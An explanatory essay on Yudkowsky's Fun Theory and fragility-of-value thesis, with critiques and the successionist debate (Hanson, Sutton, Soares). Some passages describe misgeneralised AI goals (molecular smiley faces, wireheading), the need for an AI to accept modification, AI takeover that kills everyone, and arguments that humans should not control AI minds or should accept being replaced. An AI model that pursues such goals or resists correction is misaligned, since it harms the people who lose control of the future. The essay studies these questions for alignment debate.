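# Fun Theory and "Value is Fragile": Yudkowsky's case against accepting AI value drift

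## The question of AI successors, and what Fun Theory says a good future contains

Value drift is change over time in the values that steer a civilisation. It happens between human generations. Grandparents and grandchildren often disagree about marriage, religion or what makes a decent working life, and few people regard that as a catastrophe. Some people who think about advanced AI expect a larger handover, in which AI systems replace humans as the agents who shape the future. In a series of blog posts in the winter of 2008–09, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that if these AI successors had values unlike ours, the change would be of a different kind from the one between generations. He claimed that most futures not shaped by human values would contain almost nothing worth having, even by generous standards.

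Yudkowsky is an American AI theorist who in 2000 co-founded the research organisation now known as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He has spent most of his career arguing that a machine much more intelligent than people would be dangerous unless its makers gave it the right goals. The posts appeared in December 2008 and January 2009 on Overcoming Bias, the blog he shared with the economist Robin Hanson. (The two had just debated there how fast an AI could improve itself, an exchange that Hanson and Yudkowsky later published as a book.)

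A terminal value is something a person wants for its own sake, as most people want their friends to be well. An instrumental value is something a person wants only as a means, like a bus ticket. An expected utility maximiser is an agent that always picks the action with the highest average score on a fixed measure of outcomes. Given a choice between a sure 4 points and a coin flip for 10 points or nothing, it takes the flip, which averages 5. Because the measure can reward anything, such an agent could be a paperclip maximiser, the standard imaginary example of a powerful agent whose only terminal value is the number of paperclips. It would melt down a hospital for the steel, and it would build power stations because electricity has instrumental value for making paperclips.

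Human beings value many things for their own sake. In an earlier post, *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)*, Yudkowsky lists art, science, love, lust, freedom and friendship among his own terminal values, and denies that any of them reduces to happiness or to anything else. Fun Theory is his attempt to describe in more detail what people with such values would want from life once survival and comfort are secure.

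### An ordinary day in utopia

Yudkowsky condensed the series into advice for aspiring utopia writers in *31 Laws of Fun* (2009). The first test is to imagine a typical day for someone who has lived in the utopia for some time, rather than the moment they hear the good news. An exhausted peasant would be delighted to hear "You'll never have to work again", but may not be having much fun two months later. *Seq Rerun Prolegomena to a Theory of Fun*, a summary of the post that introduced the test, gives the interval as ten years. Yudkowsky also warns against filling a utopia with things people believe they ought to enjoy, such as singing hymns.

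In the guide to the series, which PeerInfinity copied to the wiki of LessWrong (the forum that grew out of these posts), a future passes or fails solely on whether readers would, on reflection, want it for themselves and others. The evidence is therefore introspection about lives nobody has led. The test corrects for one bias, the appeal of hearing good news, but there are surely others.

Most of Fun Theory's thirty-one laws fall into four groups. A worn-out carpenter might arrive in a heaven where nobody works or ages and machines supply whatever residents ask for. That heaven would conflict with laws in each group.

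### Challenge and novelty

After some weeks of rest, the carpenter wants something to do. In *High Challenge* (2008), Yudkowsky considers the usual answer, computer games. Good games contain difficult passages, so somebody writes a program that takes over when the player gets stuck. But then one programmer is making the game harder while another makes it easier, and it would be simpler to make it easy from the start. If this continues, the player ends up staring forever at a screen that says "YOU WIN".

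Yudkowsky thinks the mistake is to treat every goal as a state to reach. Some goals are, such as curing cancer. If someone had spent twenty years looking for a cure and an alien superintelligence offered them one for thirty dollars, they should take it, because a single patient's suffering outweighs all the fun of the search. But such a goal ends once someone reaches it, so a civilisation that wants to stay busy for long needs activities that are good to pursue, with real effort and a real chance of losing. Yudkowsky would therefore clear away drudgery to make room for better work, whereas the usual prophecy is that work will be abolished.

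Better work can still become repetitive. In Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*, an immortal character named Peer has altered his own mind so that carving table legs delights him, and he has finished 162,329 of them. In *Complex Novelty* (2008), Yudkowsky calls the passage utterly horrifying, though Peer is perfectly content. The last leg taught Peer nothing that the earlier ones had not, and Yudkowsky writes that a mind that changes so little "is scarcely experiencing time".

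Yudkowsky argues that learning is fun but uses up fun. Someone who solves a first Rubik's Cube discovers general ideas, such as that a sequence of moves can swap a few pieces and leave nearly everything else in place, so the next cube is mostly practice. Clever people learn faster and so might seem to run out of fun sooner, but Yudkowsky replies that intelligence also opens up new problems. A chimpanzee never tires of the ideas in a Rubik's Cube because it never has them. For any mind, the enjoyable problems lie between the trivial and the impossible, and as the mind learns, some become too easy while others come within reach. The number of problems that a mind of size N can represent grows as 2^N. Even if the number of enjoyable ones grows only as N², doubling the mind's size quadruples it, and Yudkowsky judges that even this supply would outlast the time anyone could bear to spend at one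 level. He therefore proposes a law that people should get smarter fast enough to make sense of their old experiences, but not so fast that they cannot absorb the new intelligence.

Yudkowsky uses the Busy Beaver numbers to suggest that the supply of deep insights may be endless. These numbers give the longest time that a simple abstract computer with a given number of internal states can run before it halts. The first four are 1, 6, 21 and 107. The fifth, 47,176,870, was a conjecture when he wrote and was proved in 2024. No single program can compute them all, which hints at an infinite series of discoveries, none of which follows from a summary of the earlier ones. He calls the argument only suggestive. One reader objected that people may some day copy insights from brain to brain, after which an insight will have to be new to everybody to be fun, and that solving one more arbitrary mathematical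 problem is no better than turning one more table leg. The objection has force, because the number of possible problems does not determine how many of them anyone would care about. Answering the narrower worry about eternal boredom may require less. Yudkowsky notes in *Fun Theory*, an essay on his website, that one inexhaustible kind of fun would be enough.

### Making one's own life

Suppose the machines notice the carpenter's mood and start arranging challenges that they make sure he wins. *Free to Optimize* (2009) gives an example of this kind of help. An AI ensures that a man ends up with at least $1,000,000. It predicts that he will earn $999,750 from his own work, so it gives him the other $250. By one measure, he made 99.975 per cent of his fortune himself. But if he had been someone who wouldn't work, the AI would have given him the whole million, so his work made no difference to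 the result.

If he earns E dollars, the AI that tops him up makes his total the larger of E and $1,000,000, which is the same for every E below a million. An AI that gives him a flat million and then leaves him alone makes his total E + $1,000,000. The second AI gives him four thousand times as much money but leaves him more in charge of his life, because every dollar he earns still adds to his total. Yudkowsky raises the objection that a person's preferences then depend on how the AI reached its decision as well as on what it did. He accepts this consequence, because people do sometimes care how a decision was reached.

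Hiding the assistance would not help either, because people want to steer their own lives, not merely believe that they do. Yudkowsky tentatively proposes a world with better rules and no gods who adjust individual fates. People could learn those rules and work with them instead of praying for help, as engineers do with gravity when they design aeroplanes.

Fun Theory's good future also lets people live by their own skills. Hunter-gatherers strung their own bows and whittled their own flutes, while people in most imagined futures press buttons they do not understand. *Seq Rerun Living By Your Own Strength*, a summary of the original post, grants that today's civilisation depends on specialisation, but says a richer one could let people take new strengths into themselves. *31 Laws of Fun* extends the point to choice. If a carpenter can skip any difficulty at will, the difficulty feels less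 real to him even if he never skips it.

### Other minds, and a life that adds up

The carpenter might ask for company, and the machines could build him a companion who always adores him. Yudkowsky discusses the romantic version, a partner with no inner life, in *Interpersonal Entanglement* (2009). He argues that brains are the most complicated things people deal with, and that people deal with each other through sympathy, wincing when the other winces, rather than as they deal with machinery. Love involves some kindness to kin, some negotiating with allies and some outsmarting of enemies. If a device that feels nothing replaced the partner, the most complex pleasure in human life would involve only one person.

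A commenter replied that an artificial partner need not be easy, just as a chess program can give a better game than a person. That seems right about complexity, but it does not address another of Yudkowsky's reasons, from *High Challenge*, which is that a person can care whether their beloved is real even if they could never tell the difference. Yudkowsky is less sure he can justify his hope that men and women will not split into separate species, each with its own artificial lovers, and he admits that he cannot argue someone into sharing it.

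Even with real friends, the carpenter's days may be a series of splendid but disconnected games. An evening's game doesn't affect the next morning, so, as PeerInfinity, Unnamed and Wellthisisaninconvenience explain in *Less Wrong/2009 Articles/Summaries*, it will probably move him less than a much milder event in real life. Yudkowsky wants choices to have long-term consequences, and he wants each life to get better as it goes on, partly through surprises that the person can hope for but not foresee.

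People adjust to whatever they have (after a month, a new sports car seems less wonderful), and Yudkowsky hesitates to remove this tendency because it is so close to boredom, which he wants to keep. A good life therefore has to keep improving. If each improvement needs proportionally more matter and energy, this can't last long. A mind that starts with the roughly 10^26 atoms of a human brain and needs one per cent more every year will exhaust a galaxy of some 10^68 atoms in under ten thousand years. How long a mind can live well thus depends on how much extra value each addition to the mind can yield, which nobody knows.

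### What a short phrase hides

People who say AI successors would be a fine replacement for humanity as long as they had enjoyable experiences usually have more than enjoyment in mind. They also expect the experiences to vary and teach something, and the successors to run their own lives and have company. Peer has enjoyable experiences, and so would the man in front of the "YOU WIN" screen, after a small change to his brain. So would a wirehead, someone who lives on direct stimulation of the brain's pleasure centres. LessWrong's wiki article *Fun Theory* gives wireheading as the plainest case of maximising one human preference and dropping the rest. A life can meet some of these conditions without meeting the others. Peer has plenty of enjoyment but learns nothing, and the man with the $250 works hard without affecting how things turn out.

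Nobody notices the extra conditions in ordinary life because other people already meet them. Even the desire not to do the same thing forever is complex, as Yudkowsky argues in *In Praise of Boredom* (2009). His claim that a future could lose nearly all its value by missing just one such component depends on there being many of them, which he tries to show in Fun Theory. He expects a good future to shock people alive now, much as the present would shock Benjamin Franklin, so Fun Theory does not require the future to look familiar.

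### Do human preferences reach far enough?

A commenter writing as Roko raised a different worry under the guide to the series. Roko argued that nothing is good apart from what somebody wants, and that a human mind can hold only a finite amount of information about what it wants. The preferences shared by a whole group contain even less. In Roko's view, curing ageing, depression and dull jobs would produce a pleasant society that differs from the present one by rather little information. Anyone who kept optimising after that would have no preferences left to follow, and would absorb noise from their surroundings and mistake it for a preference.

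Vladimir Nesov, another commenter, answered with an analogy to pi. A formula for pi fits on a scrap of paper and determines every digit, even though someone carrying the paper cannot see the ten-thousandth one. Similarly, a person may hold a morality that determines the answers to questions about the distant future, even though they cannot work those answers out.

Roko found the comparison interesting but questioned it on two points. The hundredth digit barely changes pi's value, so perhaps the later refinements of a good future hardly matter either. And if human values are a program that runs forever, its distant output might depend on trivia such as someone's hormone levels on the day it started. On the second point, Nesov replied that computing a million digits makes the result no more dependent on thermal noise than computing a hundred. On the first, he suggested thinking of the digits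 as arriving over time, so that each late digit could matter as much in its own day as the early ones do now.

The comparison shows that later choices need not be arbitrary just because there is little information to begin with. It does not show that human preferences are more like a formula, with one correct continuation, than like a sketch that different people would finish differently. Roko called that an open question, and it still is. If human values have a definite continuation, a civilisation can drift away from it, and AI successors with other values would have done so. If they have none, part of what our own remote descendants care about will also be arbitrary, and on those matters AI successors would be no more mistaken than our descendants.

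## Why losing one part of human value could lose nearly everything

*Value is Fragile*, which Yudkowsky posted on 29 January 2009, argues that any future will contain "almost nothing of worth" unless it is shaped by a goal system with "detailed reliable inheritance from human morals and metamorals". Metamorals are the standards by which people judge and revise their own morals, such as the sense of fairness that leads someone to drop a family custom. Yudkowsky therefore allows values to change a great deal, as long as the changes meet standards that people inherited. He would be content with a galaxy of beings whose pleasures he could not understand, but he fears a dull future that nobody would mourn.

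### Complicated things need not be fragile

The thesis draws on two claims. The first, complexity of value, is that what humans value cannot be reduced to one short rule. The second, fragility of value, is that a future missing even one of several components of human value could lose nearly all its worth. Either can hold without the other. A photograph contains millions of numbers but is still recognisable with one pixel in twenty missing, while a four-digit PIN is simple but useless if one digit is wrong. LessWrong's *Complexity of value* compares human values to a phone number. Someone who dials nine of the ten digits correctly does not reach a person 90 per cent similar to their friend.

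Yudkowsky gives a later version of the argument in *Complexity of value*, an entry on Arbital, a website he helped to set up. He imagines that an exact description of worthwhile happiness takes 1,000 bytes. If value is complex, the description can't be made much shorter. If value is also fragile, an AI that has 950 of the bytes may produce none of the value instead of 95 per cent of it. For example, the missing 50 bytes might be the ones that require somebody to be conscious.

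The evidence that human value is complex is mostly a list, compiled by the philosopher William Frankena, of things that many cultures seem to value for their own sake, including knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom, self-expression and adventure. To test whether some of these are only means to others, for instance whether people want freedom only because it makes them happy, Yudkowsky imagines an agent that wants only happiness. If it had little power, it might give people a little more freedom, but if it had great power, it would do better to build a vast number of brains and set them all to maximum happiness, without giving them any freedom.

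Arbital adds a counting argument. There are about 10^24 times as many 1,000-byte strings as 990-byte ones, so almost no 1,000-byte string can be shortened by even ten bytes. This is weak evidence by itself, because human values are not a random string, and long non-random data can have a short description. For example, a few laws of motion can generate tables of planetary positions that once filled whole volumes. Frankena's list is better evidence, since philosophers have been trying to reduce it to a single item since at least Jeremy Bentham, who chose pleasure, and they still disagree.

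### Three minds with one value missing

In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky argues that losing one part of human value could lose nearly everything. He describes minds that share almost all human values. One lacks only boredom, so it finds the best experience it can and replays it everywhere it can reach until the end of time.

Yudkowsky also imagines a mind that knows which feelings people enjoy, but not that those feelings should correspond to anything real. It feels that it has made an important discovery, found the perfect lover and helped a friend, and that everything it experiences is new, but none of this is true. It has become what philosophers call an experience machine, a device that makes people feel they are living a good life when they are not.

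Yudkowsky then considers the reverse case, an agent that values everything humans value except conscious experience. It makes real discoveries, but nobody is there to enjoy them. He admits he does not know whether such an agent is possible, because consciousness still confuses him.

Yudkowsky claims that more than one possible "single blow" would destroy all value, and that others would not. A civilisation that lost its taste for opera, for example, might be only slightly worse off. This makes his claim easier to believe, but his three chosen cases can show only that some omissions would be terrible, not how likely an AI's errors are to be among them. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's *An Even Deeper Atheism* (2024) credits the researcher Katja Grace with observing that these are rather specific ways of being slightly different from humans. In the bolder 1,000-byte version of the claim, Yudkowsky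 expects value to fall off rapidly as the description changes. The three cases do not support anything so general.

The three examples are not equally convincing. It is easy to agree that nothing good happens if nobody is conscious. But suppose the mind without boredom replays a real and joyful afternoon among friends, which is surely worth having once. If repeats add nothing, a billion replays are worth no more than one, and nearly all the resources of the universe are wasted. But someone who thinks each replay is as good as the first will conclude that this future contains an enormous amount of value.

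### Why a short instruction would not do

Yudkowsky put the argument to AI researchers in *Complex Value Systems are Required to Realize Valuable Futures*, a paper for a 2011 conference on artificial general intelligence. The proceedings contain a much shorter version, *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (2011). He had noticed two common reactions to the problem of ensuring that a superintelligent system turns out well. Some people say constraining it is unnecessary or undesirable, and others propose a simple design they think will be enough.

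Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist, published one such design in 2001, and Yudkowsky quotes it at the start of *Magical Categories*. Simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then hard-wire what these machines learned into more intelligent machines as their innate values, so that human happiness rewarded them. Yudkowsky objected that such a machine might fill the galaxy with molecular pictures of smiling faces. Hibbard thought this absurd because it assumed a machine intelligent enough to do that but not intelligent enough to recognise a human being.

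Yudkowsky replied that the machine need not be stupid. Early on, it cannot make molecular smiley faces, so its trainers never get to tell it that they do not count. The rule it learns can fit every example they give it and still treat the tiny faces as happy people. The machine will not check the rule and reject it if it is wrong, because the rule is part of the machine itself. The dispute is about what a machine pursues, so it is not settled by the fact that AI systems today can easily tell a happy person from a picture of one. A machine can recognise that difference without its goals depending on it.

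Adding detail to the instruction helps less than one might expect. Arbital describes a hypothetical AI whose makers want it to produce worthwhile happiness. The AI first suggests filling the universe with tiny learning programs that receive high rewards. After some explanation it suggests a wirehead, and after more explanation, a person in a convincing simulation. When its makers say that relationships should be real, it asks what makes a real relationship good. Each answer the makers give contains something that their earlier answers did not imply.

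Yudkowsky concludes in the 2011 paper that the problem is solvable, though not simply. He recommends that an AI learn human values in detail and inherit them as a starting point for further reflection. The complexity of those values is therefore an argument against writing down a short, finished goal, but it does not rule out a short procedure for learning a long one, if somebody can find a procedure that works.

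### Adding, multiplying and sharing

How much of a future's value is lost when one component is missing depends on how the components combine. For example, a future scored from 0 to 1 on each of ten components might score 1 on nine of them and 0 on the last. If its value is the sum of the scores, it keeps 90 per cent of the maximum. If its value is the product, it keeps nothing. Human values are equally complex in both cases but fragile only in the second, so complexity alone does not make them fragile.

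When a future's scores on different factors are multiplied, the product can be very low even if no score is zero. The philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse give an example in an essay from MacAskill's series *Better Futures* (2025), written for the research organisation Forethought. Their six scores average 0.78, but one is 0.03, so the product is only 0.02. In their toy model, each of N factors takes a random value between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. The expected average score is 0.5 however many factors there are, but the expected product is (1/2)^N, which is about 0.03 for five factors. With five factors, a future that beats three-quarters of the others scores only 0.034, while the best one in a thousand score 0.48 or more.

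MacAskill and Moorhouse support the model with the example of a person whose life is going well in every way except for chronic pain or severe depression. That person's wellbeing may be closer to average than to that of people with the best lives. This is good evidence that the parts of a life interact. But an average life is worth much more than nothing, so wellbeing seems to be something between a sum and a product of its parts. Consciousness may well multiply everything else, while other parts may only add to the total.

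A component of human value can also be among an AI's goals and still receive no resources. Suppose an AI has 100 units of resources to divide between our goal and another one. Each unit adds 1 point to the AI's score if it goes to our goal and 2 points if it goes to the other, however many units that goal already has. If our goal gets x units, the total score is x + 2(100 − x) = 200 − x, which is highest when x is zero. The AI values our goal but gives it nothing, because every unit adds more to the score when it goes to the other goal.

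Now suppose that both goals have equal logarithmic returns, so that each extra unit matters less than the one before. The AI maximises ln x + ln(100 − x), and each goal gets 50 units. Even if the AI gave the other goal twice the weight, ours would get a third of the resources. So people might do well under an AI with somewhat wrong values if its goals have diminishing returns. A paperclip maximiser's goal does not, since the billionth paperclip counts as much as the first. Diminishing returns also don't help if our goal is missing from the AI's values altogether, as boredom was in Yudkowsky's example.

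### Robust once somebody has spelled them out?

A LessWrong post, *On the fragility of values*, accepts that omitting one component of human values could be disastrous, but argues that a complete description would be robust to small errors. In its toy model, U is the lowest score among a hundred components, such as friendship, love and autonomy. V is the same measure without autonomy. An AI that maximises V has no reason to raise autonomy above zero, so its world scores zero on U.

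Suppose instead that the programmers include all hundred components but accidentally add an error term W, which is always between 0 and 1. The AI maximises U + W, so the world it chooses must have a total at least as high as that of the best world according to U. Since W can differ by at most one point between the two worlds, the chosen world is at most one point worse by U. If one point of U matters little, the result is nearly ideal.

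This shows that some bounded errors are harmless even under extreme optimisation. It does not show that omissions are harmless, which was Yudkowsky's concern. An unbounded error, such as a term for the number of paperclips, could also still outweigh U.

Readers of the post also disputed the part about omissions. One argued that people produce plenty of carbon dioxide without trying to maximise it, so an AI might produce autonomy as a by-product. The reply was that most things nobody aims at do not get made. Industry, for example, mass-produces only a few of all possible molecules.

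Another commenter thought the whole problem came from trying to load human values into an AI all at once. Most people who hear a twelve-digit number once will make a mistake when they write it down. If they write each digit as they hear it, and the speaker corrects them, they will probably get it right. Children learn good enough ethics through training and correction, and adults whose values aren't identical get along by telling each other when something annoys them.

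This is a strong objection to the idea that any initial mistake is fatal, and AI developers do train their systems instead of writing the values out by hand. Arbital also recommends error correction, but warns that the training examples may leave some of the 1,000 bytes undetermined, as they did with the molecular smiley faces. It also warns that a highly intelligent AI has to be willing to let people modify it, so its makers must get this willingness right before they can rely on correcting the rest. *Value is Fragile* describes what happens after the chance to make corrections has gone, when nothing with the lost value remains to bring it back.

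### The same argument applied to people

The best reason Carlsmith finds for why small differences in values should matter so much is a form of Goodhart's law. This is roughly the idea that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it, as exam results do when teachers teach only to the exam. A slightly wrong measure of value may agree fairly well with the true one across familiar situations, but an extreme optimiser searches a far larger range of possibilities, where the agreement breaks down. The possibility that scores highest on the wrong measure is then a random pick by the true measure, and a random arrangement of matter is worth almost nothing.

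Carlsmith does not consider this a proof, because someone would still have to show when and why the agreement breaks down. On this argument, though, fragility depends on how hard the agent optimises. For example, two people with different theories of happiness would both start by curing diseases and would disagree only later.

This reasoning applies beyond AI. Carlsmith quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who compares moral theories to train lines in the San Francisco Bay Area. Any train will take a passenger from Balboa Park to West Oakland, but after that the red line goes to Richmond and the green line to Warm Springs. Similarly, classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, agree on most practical questions with negative utilitarians, who care only about reducing suffering. But with unlimited power, classical utilitarians would fill the universe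 with bliss, while negative utilitarians might prefer it empty.

Some of Carlsmith's friends would accept endless repetition of the best experience, or life in an experience machine, both of which Yudkowsky counts as fatal. If they still held these views after careful reflection, they would be close to paperclip maximisers from his point of view. Taken to its limit, this reasoning would lead a person to distrust even their own future self, who might have changed slightly after reading a book.

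Yudkowsky does not believe this, and neither does Carlsmith, who thinks many people would do far better than paperclips if they had such power. One could avoid the conclusion by claiming that humans would come to agree if they reflected for long enough, but Carlsmith calls this a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis". One could also claim that the differences between people are too small to cause such a loss. In that case value can survive some error, but we would still need to know how much, and whether an AI trained to be kind in familiar human situations might stay within that limit.

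Value drift between human generations raises the same difficulty. If the slightest difference in values were fatal, our descendants would ruin the future just as AI successors would. Yudkowsky therefore needs value to survive the differences between generations but not those between humans and AIs. This is plausible, because people have similar bodies, genes and brains. But it is a claim about how much minds differ, which the fragility of value cannot establish.

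Carlsmith suggests that the danger may come as much from an agent's power as from its values. Among humans, laws, rivals and other checks prevent any one person from ruling everyone else. A reader of his essay pointed out that population growth adds people whose values differ from one's own, and that this does not usually make anyone worse off. This comparison holds if the newcomers trade and cooperate. Carlsmith doubts that having many AIs would be enough, since a world shared between AIs that want staples and AIs that want drawing pins may be hardly better than one full of paperclips.

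### A narrow target even for humans

People might also miss most of the available value even without an AI takeover. MacAskill and Moorhouse measure futures on a scale where extinction scores 0 and the best future humanity could feasibly achieve scores 1. A future scores 0.3 if it is as good as a gamble with a 30 per cent chance of the best future and a 70 per cent chance of extinction. They call a future "mostly-great" if it scores above 0.5.

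Their test case is a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion happy people live more or less as they please, at peace and in a restored natural world. Most readers would probably rate it highly, but its inhabitants might be wrong about how to treat digital minds, or about what makes a life go well, and never notice. It may also be too small. If value grows in proportion to resources, an ideal society that filled the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of the possible value, because about 20 billion galaxies are within reach.

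Some moral views avoid this by limiting how much value a future can have. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that most of these views are demanding in other ways. If good and bad things count on separate scales, a civilisation spread across 10^22 stars can fall short of mostly-great by putting one part in 10^22 of its resources to bad use, since that is a whole star system of bad things. A view that subtracts the bad from the good before applying the limit is less demanding. But on that view, a tiny change in the balance could lift a future from as bad as extinction to nearly ideal, which they find hard to accept.

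A narrow target can still be a likely outcome. Very few ways of shaping metal produce an aeroplane, yet aeroplanes are common because engineers aim for them. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) mostly casts doubt on the idea that people would aim for the best future in the same way. Two walkers who start from the same spot will be close together after ten metres, but they may be far apart after a hundred miles. Even two people who became classical utilitarians could disagree about which experiences are best and what kind of brain produces them most efficiently.

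Trade is more promising. People who want a common-sense utopia could take the Milky Way and leave the other galaxies to people who want the greatest possible total of wellbeing. Each group would get nearly everything it wanted, because the first needs so little. Two groups that both wanted as many galaxies as possible, for different purposes, would have much less to offer each other. Some groups might also extort concessions by threatening to create things that others consider terrible. MacAskill once estimated that, if humanity survives, the expected value of the future is under 1 per cent of what it could be. After working through these arguments, he raised his estimate to 5 to 10 per cent.

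The common-sense utopia would be wonderful to live in even if it scored close to zero on this scale, whereas Yudkowsky is predicting worthless futures. Forethought's estimate does narrow the gap in value between a future run by humans and one run by AI successors. If humans can expect to achieve only 5 to 10 per cent of the best possible value, then successors who produced nothing of worth would lose that 5 to 10 per cent, which is still everything that humanity could otherwise have expected.

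## The case for accepting AI successors, and Soares's reply

Successionism is the view that it would be acceptable or good for AI successors to replace humans. Some of its holders doubt that the successors would waste the future, and some doubt that humans are entitled to decide the future for their successors. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes an invitation-only symposium on creating a "Worthy Successor" to humanity, where Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, protested that he wanted AI to be a tool for people.

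Two well-known academics, the economist Hanson and the computer scientist Richard Sutton, have argued for accepting AI successors. Hanson shared a blog with Yudkowsky, and Sutton pioneered reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns by trial and error from rewards.

### Descendants or rivals

Hanson's main claim in *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023) is that AIs will be "literally our descendants". He uses "genes" to mean whatever parts of a person shape their descendants' behaviour, and he thinks most human genes in this sense have been in culture for at least ten thousand years. People are now giving AIs a tendency to value love, laughter, music, law and liberty. Those AIs will help build better ones, which will tend to inherit these values.

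Hanson compares AI with space travel. He thinks it would be a mistake to ban emigration from Earth on the grounds that space is much bigger and its settlers might one day overpower the people who stayed behind. No settlers exist yet, and the future inhabitants of Earth and of space are equally descendants of people alive now. In *Is AI Like the Internet, or Something Stranger?* (2024), a collection of short essays by David Brin, Hanson, Mike Godwin and others, he adds that evolution gave creatures two ways to relate to others, fighting rivals and indulging descendants. Humans have "long expected, and accepted" that their descendants will have different values, become more powerful and win conflicts with them. In his view, people who want to control the minds of future AIs are treating their own descendants as rivals.

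The appeal to evolution is the weakest part of this argument. Natural selection favours having more descendants, but few people who use contraception think they have made a mistake. The definition of a descendant is more interesting, though it makes descent a matter of degree. A paperclip maximiser that inherited our metallurgy but none of our affections would carry some of our "genes", while the space settlers would carry nearly all of them. So whether AIs deserve the indulgence that parents give their children depends on how much of what we care about they inherit.

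### The charge of entitlement

Sutton thinks succession by AIs or AI-enhanced humans is inevitable. In *Richard Sutton* (2025), he gave the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel a four-step argument: no government or organisation acts for humanity as a whole, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, they won't stop at the human level, and over time the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

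Even if all four steps hold, they don't show that succession would be good, and Sutton says it could go well or badly. He welcomes it for other reasons. He sees it as one of the great stages of the universe, which produced stars, then planets, then life, and now things that intelligent beings design and understand. He also thinks the present state of the world is "pretty bad", so he is open to change. And he warns against feeling entitled to a future that suits humans because they were here first. People want different futures, so he expects those who insist on the one they want to end up in conflict, and he would prefer them to work on their own lives and families.

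Sutton has not softened his position since. In *The future of AI* (2026), a talk at a mathematics institute in Los Angeles, he urged people to embrace AI with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure", and to seek decentralised cooperation instead of central control based on fear.

Patel objected that kinship is not enough. He pointed out that the Nazis were human, yet most people would hesitate to hand power to a generation of them. Similarly, he said, someone who was unhappy under the tsar had good reason to ask what kind of change the Bolsheviks were offering. He suggested that people treat AIs as good parents treat their children, teaching them to be honest and to refuse to do harm, but not planning their careers. Sutton asked whether there are values that everyone can agree on. Patel thought not, but said that parents can still give their children a good education. Sutton accepted much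 of this and added that change should be voluntary.

That condition is hard to reconcile with another of Sutton's remarks, which concerns an outcome nobody would have volunteered for. He imagines that AIs take over and kill everyone, and asks, "is it so bad that humans are not the final form of intelligent life". Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, quote the remark in *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025).

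Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has summarised the successionist position without relying on stages of the universe or a special definition of children. In his summary, successionists accept that humans and AIs will probably want different things, and that humans would prefer the universe to follow human wishes. But they think it would be wrong to make enormous sacrifices for this or to keep AIs as servants forever, because we would not want to be treated that way in their place. They add that we have benefited from our ancestors' openness to changes in values, including some changes our ancestors would have preferred to avoid.

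This is the strongest version because it appeals to fairness, which its opponents also value. The argument from our ancestors is weaker than the one about servants. As Christiano acknowledges in his summary, our ancestors may have been open to change only because they couldn't prevent it. We also judge the result by the values that won, and a paperclip maximiser judging by its own values would likewise approve of not having been stopped.

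### Benjamin Franklin and the drifting standard

Yudkowsky, too, welcomes changes that would shock people alive now. In *Eutopia is Scary* (2009), he argues that a good future would disturb us because it was better, not because of some hidden flaw. He suggests that Benjamin Franklin might agree that life had improved by the early twenty-first century and still be amazed, disgusted and frightened by it. As an example of what has changed, Yudkowsky notes that people in the sixteenth century set cats on fire for entertainment.

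He tried to invent such a world for a story, adding ideas that were arguably good but offended him. Its people never discuss science in public, for the same reason people now avoid giving away the end of a film, and they have no textbooks. After a while he began to wonder whether getting rid of textbooks might really be a good idea.

But Yudkowsky doesn't think a shocking change is likely to be good, since most possible changes make things worse. People can pick out the few good changes only by their metamorals, the standards they use to judge changes in their morals, and *Value is Fragile* locates these standards in "our brains alone". Children who reject their parents' morals use standards that they largely share with their parents. An AI without those standards could make sweeping changes without improving anything.

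The standards drift too, which complicates this answer. If each generation approves of the next small change, a hundred such changes may still produce values that the first generation would have hated. We can't check for this by looking back, because random drift would also look like progress. Suppose a civilisation's values took one random step of length 1 each generation, with no standard to guide them. The average squared distance between today's values and those of n generations ago would be n. The earlier people lived, the further their values would be from ours on average, so history would look like steady progress towards the truth.

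Readers of the Franklin argument saw the difficulty. One commenter under *[SEQ RERUN] Eutopia is Scary* imagined sending a freezing European peasant from about the year 1000 back to the public baths of ancient Rome. He would be more comfortable there but horrified by the worship of many gods, even though he had travelled in the "wrong" direction. Another, under *Utopian hope versus reality*, imagined a visitor from the past who admires our health and long lives but finds his own values "practically extinct" and sees us as paperclip maximisers.

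Some past changes fit Yudkowsky's account well. Opponents of slavery often appealed to religious beliefs that slaveholders already professed, so they could argue that abolition was an improvement by the slaveholders' own standards. The decline of obedience to parents is harder to describe that way. A strict father from 1700 might learn every relevant fact about modern families and still think we had lost something important.

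Even he would find people today who love their children and get bored, and some of them would agree with him. The loss between generations has been real but partial. Yudkowsky's phrase "our brains alone" is now outdated, however. Today's AI systems learn from an enormous amount of human writing, including arguments about what counts as moral progress, so they represent human standards in some form, though this doesn't determine what they pursue.

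Hanson thinks people exaggerate the difference between the two kinds of drift. His blog post *AI fear is mostly fear of future* compares the fear that one AI will suddenly improve itself and take over with the future he expects by default, in which our descendants have different values from ours and more power than we do. The remaining differences include speed and the fact that the AI is made of metal and mathematics, and he asks whether what it is made of can matter so much. He grants that a world of many competing descendants is more likely than a single AI to respect the property of obsolete humans.

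If ordinary value drift is as dangerous as Hanson suggests, one could accept both ordinary and AI drift or try to prevent both. A commenter under *Robin Hanson and I talk about AI risk* would put off any large drift until people understand it, since a civilisation with a billion years ahead of it can spend more than ten years thinking. The commenter admits that people might never finish thinking, which would stifle the future permanently.

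### Ants, puppets and ice cream

In 2023, Soares replied to people who favor accepting AI successors, starting with where he agrees with them. Like Yudkowsky, he would welcome a future full of strange minds whose fun he could barely understand. He has cosmopolitan values, meaning he cares that all sentient beings flourish in their own ways, however unlike us they are. But he expects AIs, on the present course, to produce a future with no fun at all.

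In one of Soares's parables, humans travel to the stars and meet the drones of an Ant Queen. The drones say they would love to kill the humans, take their resources and lay eggs in their corpses, but the humans are too powerful, so they offer to trade instead. The humans ask whether the drones are sentient. The drones reply that the queen is, but they can't see why it matters. The humans suggest that all sentient life must respect other sentient life, and the drones tell them that this is just something humans do.

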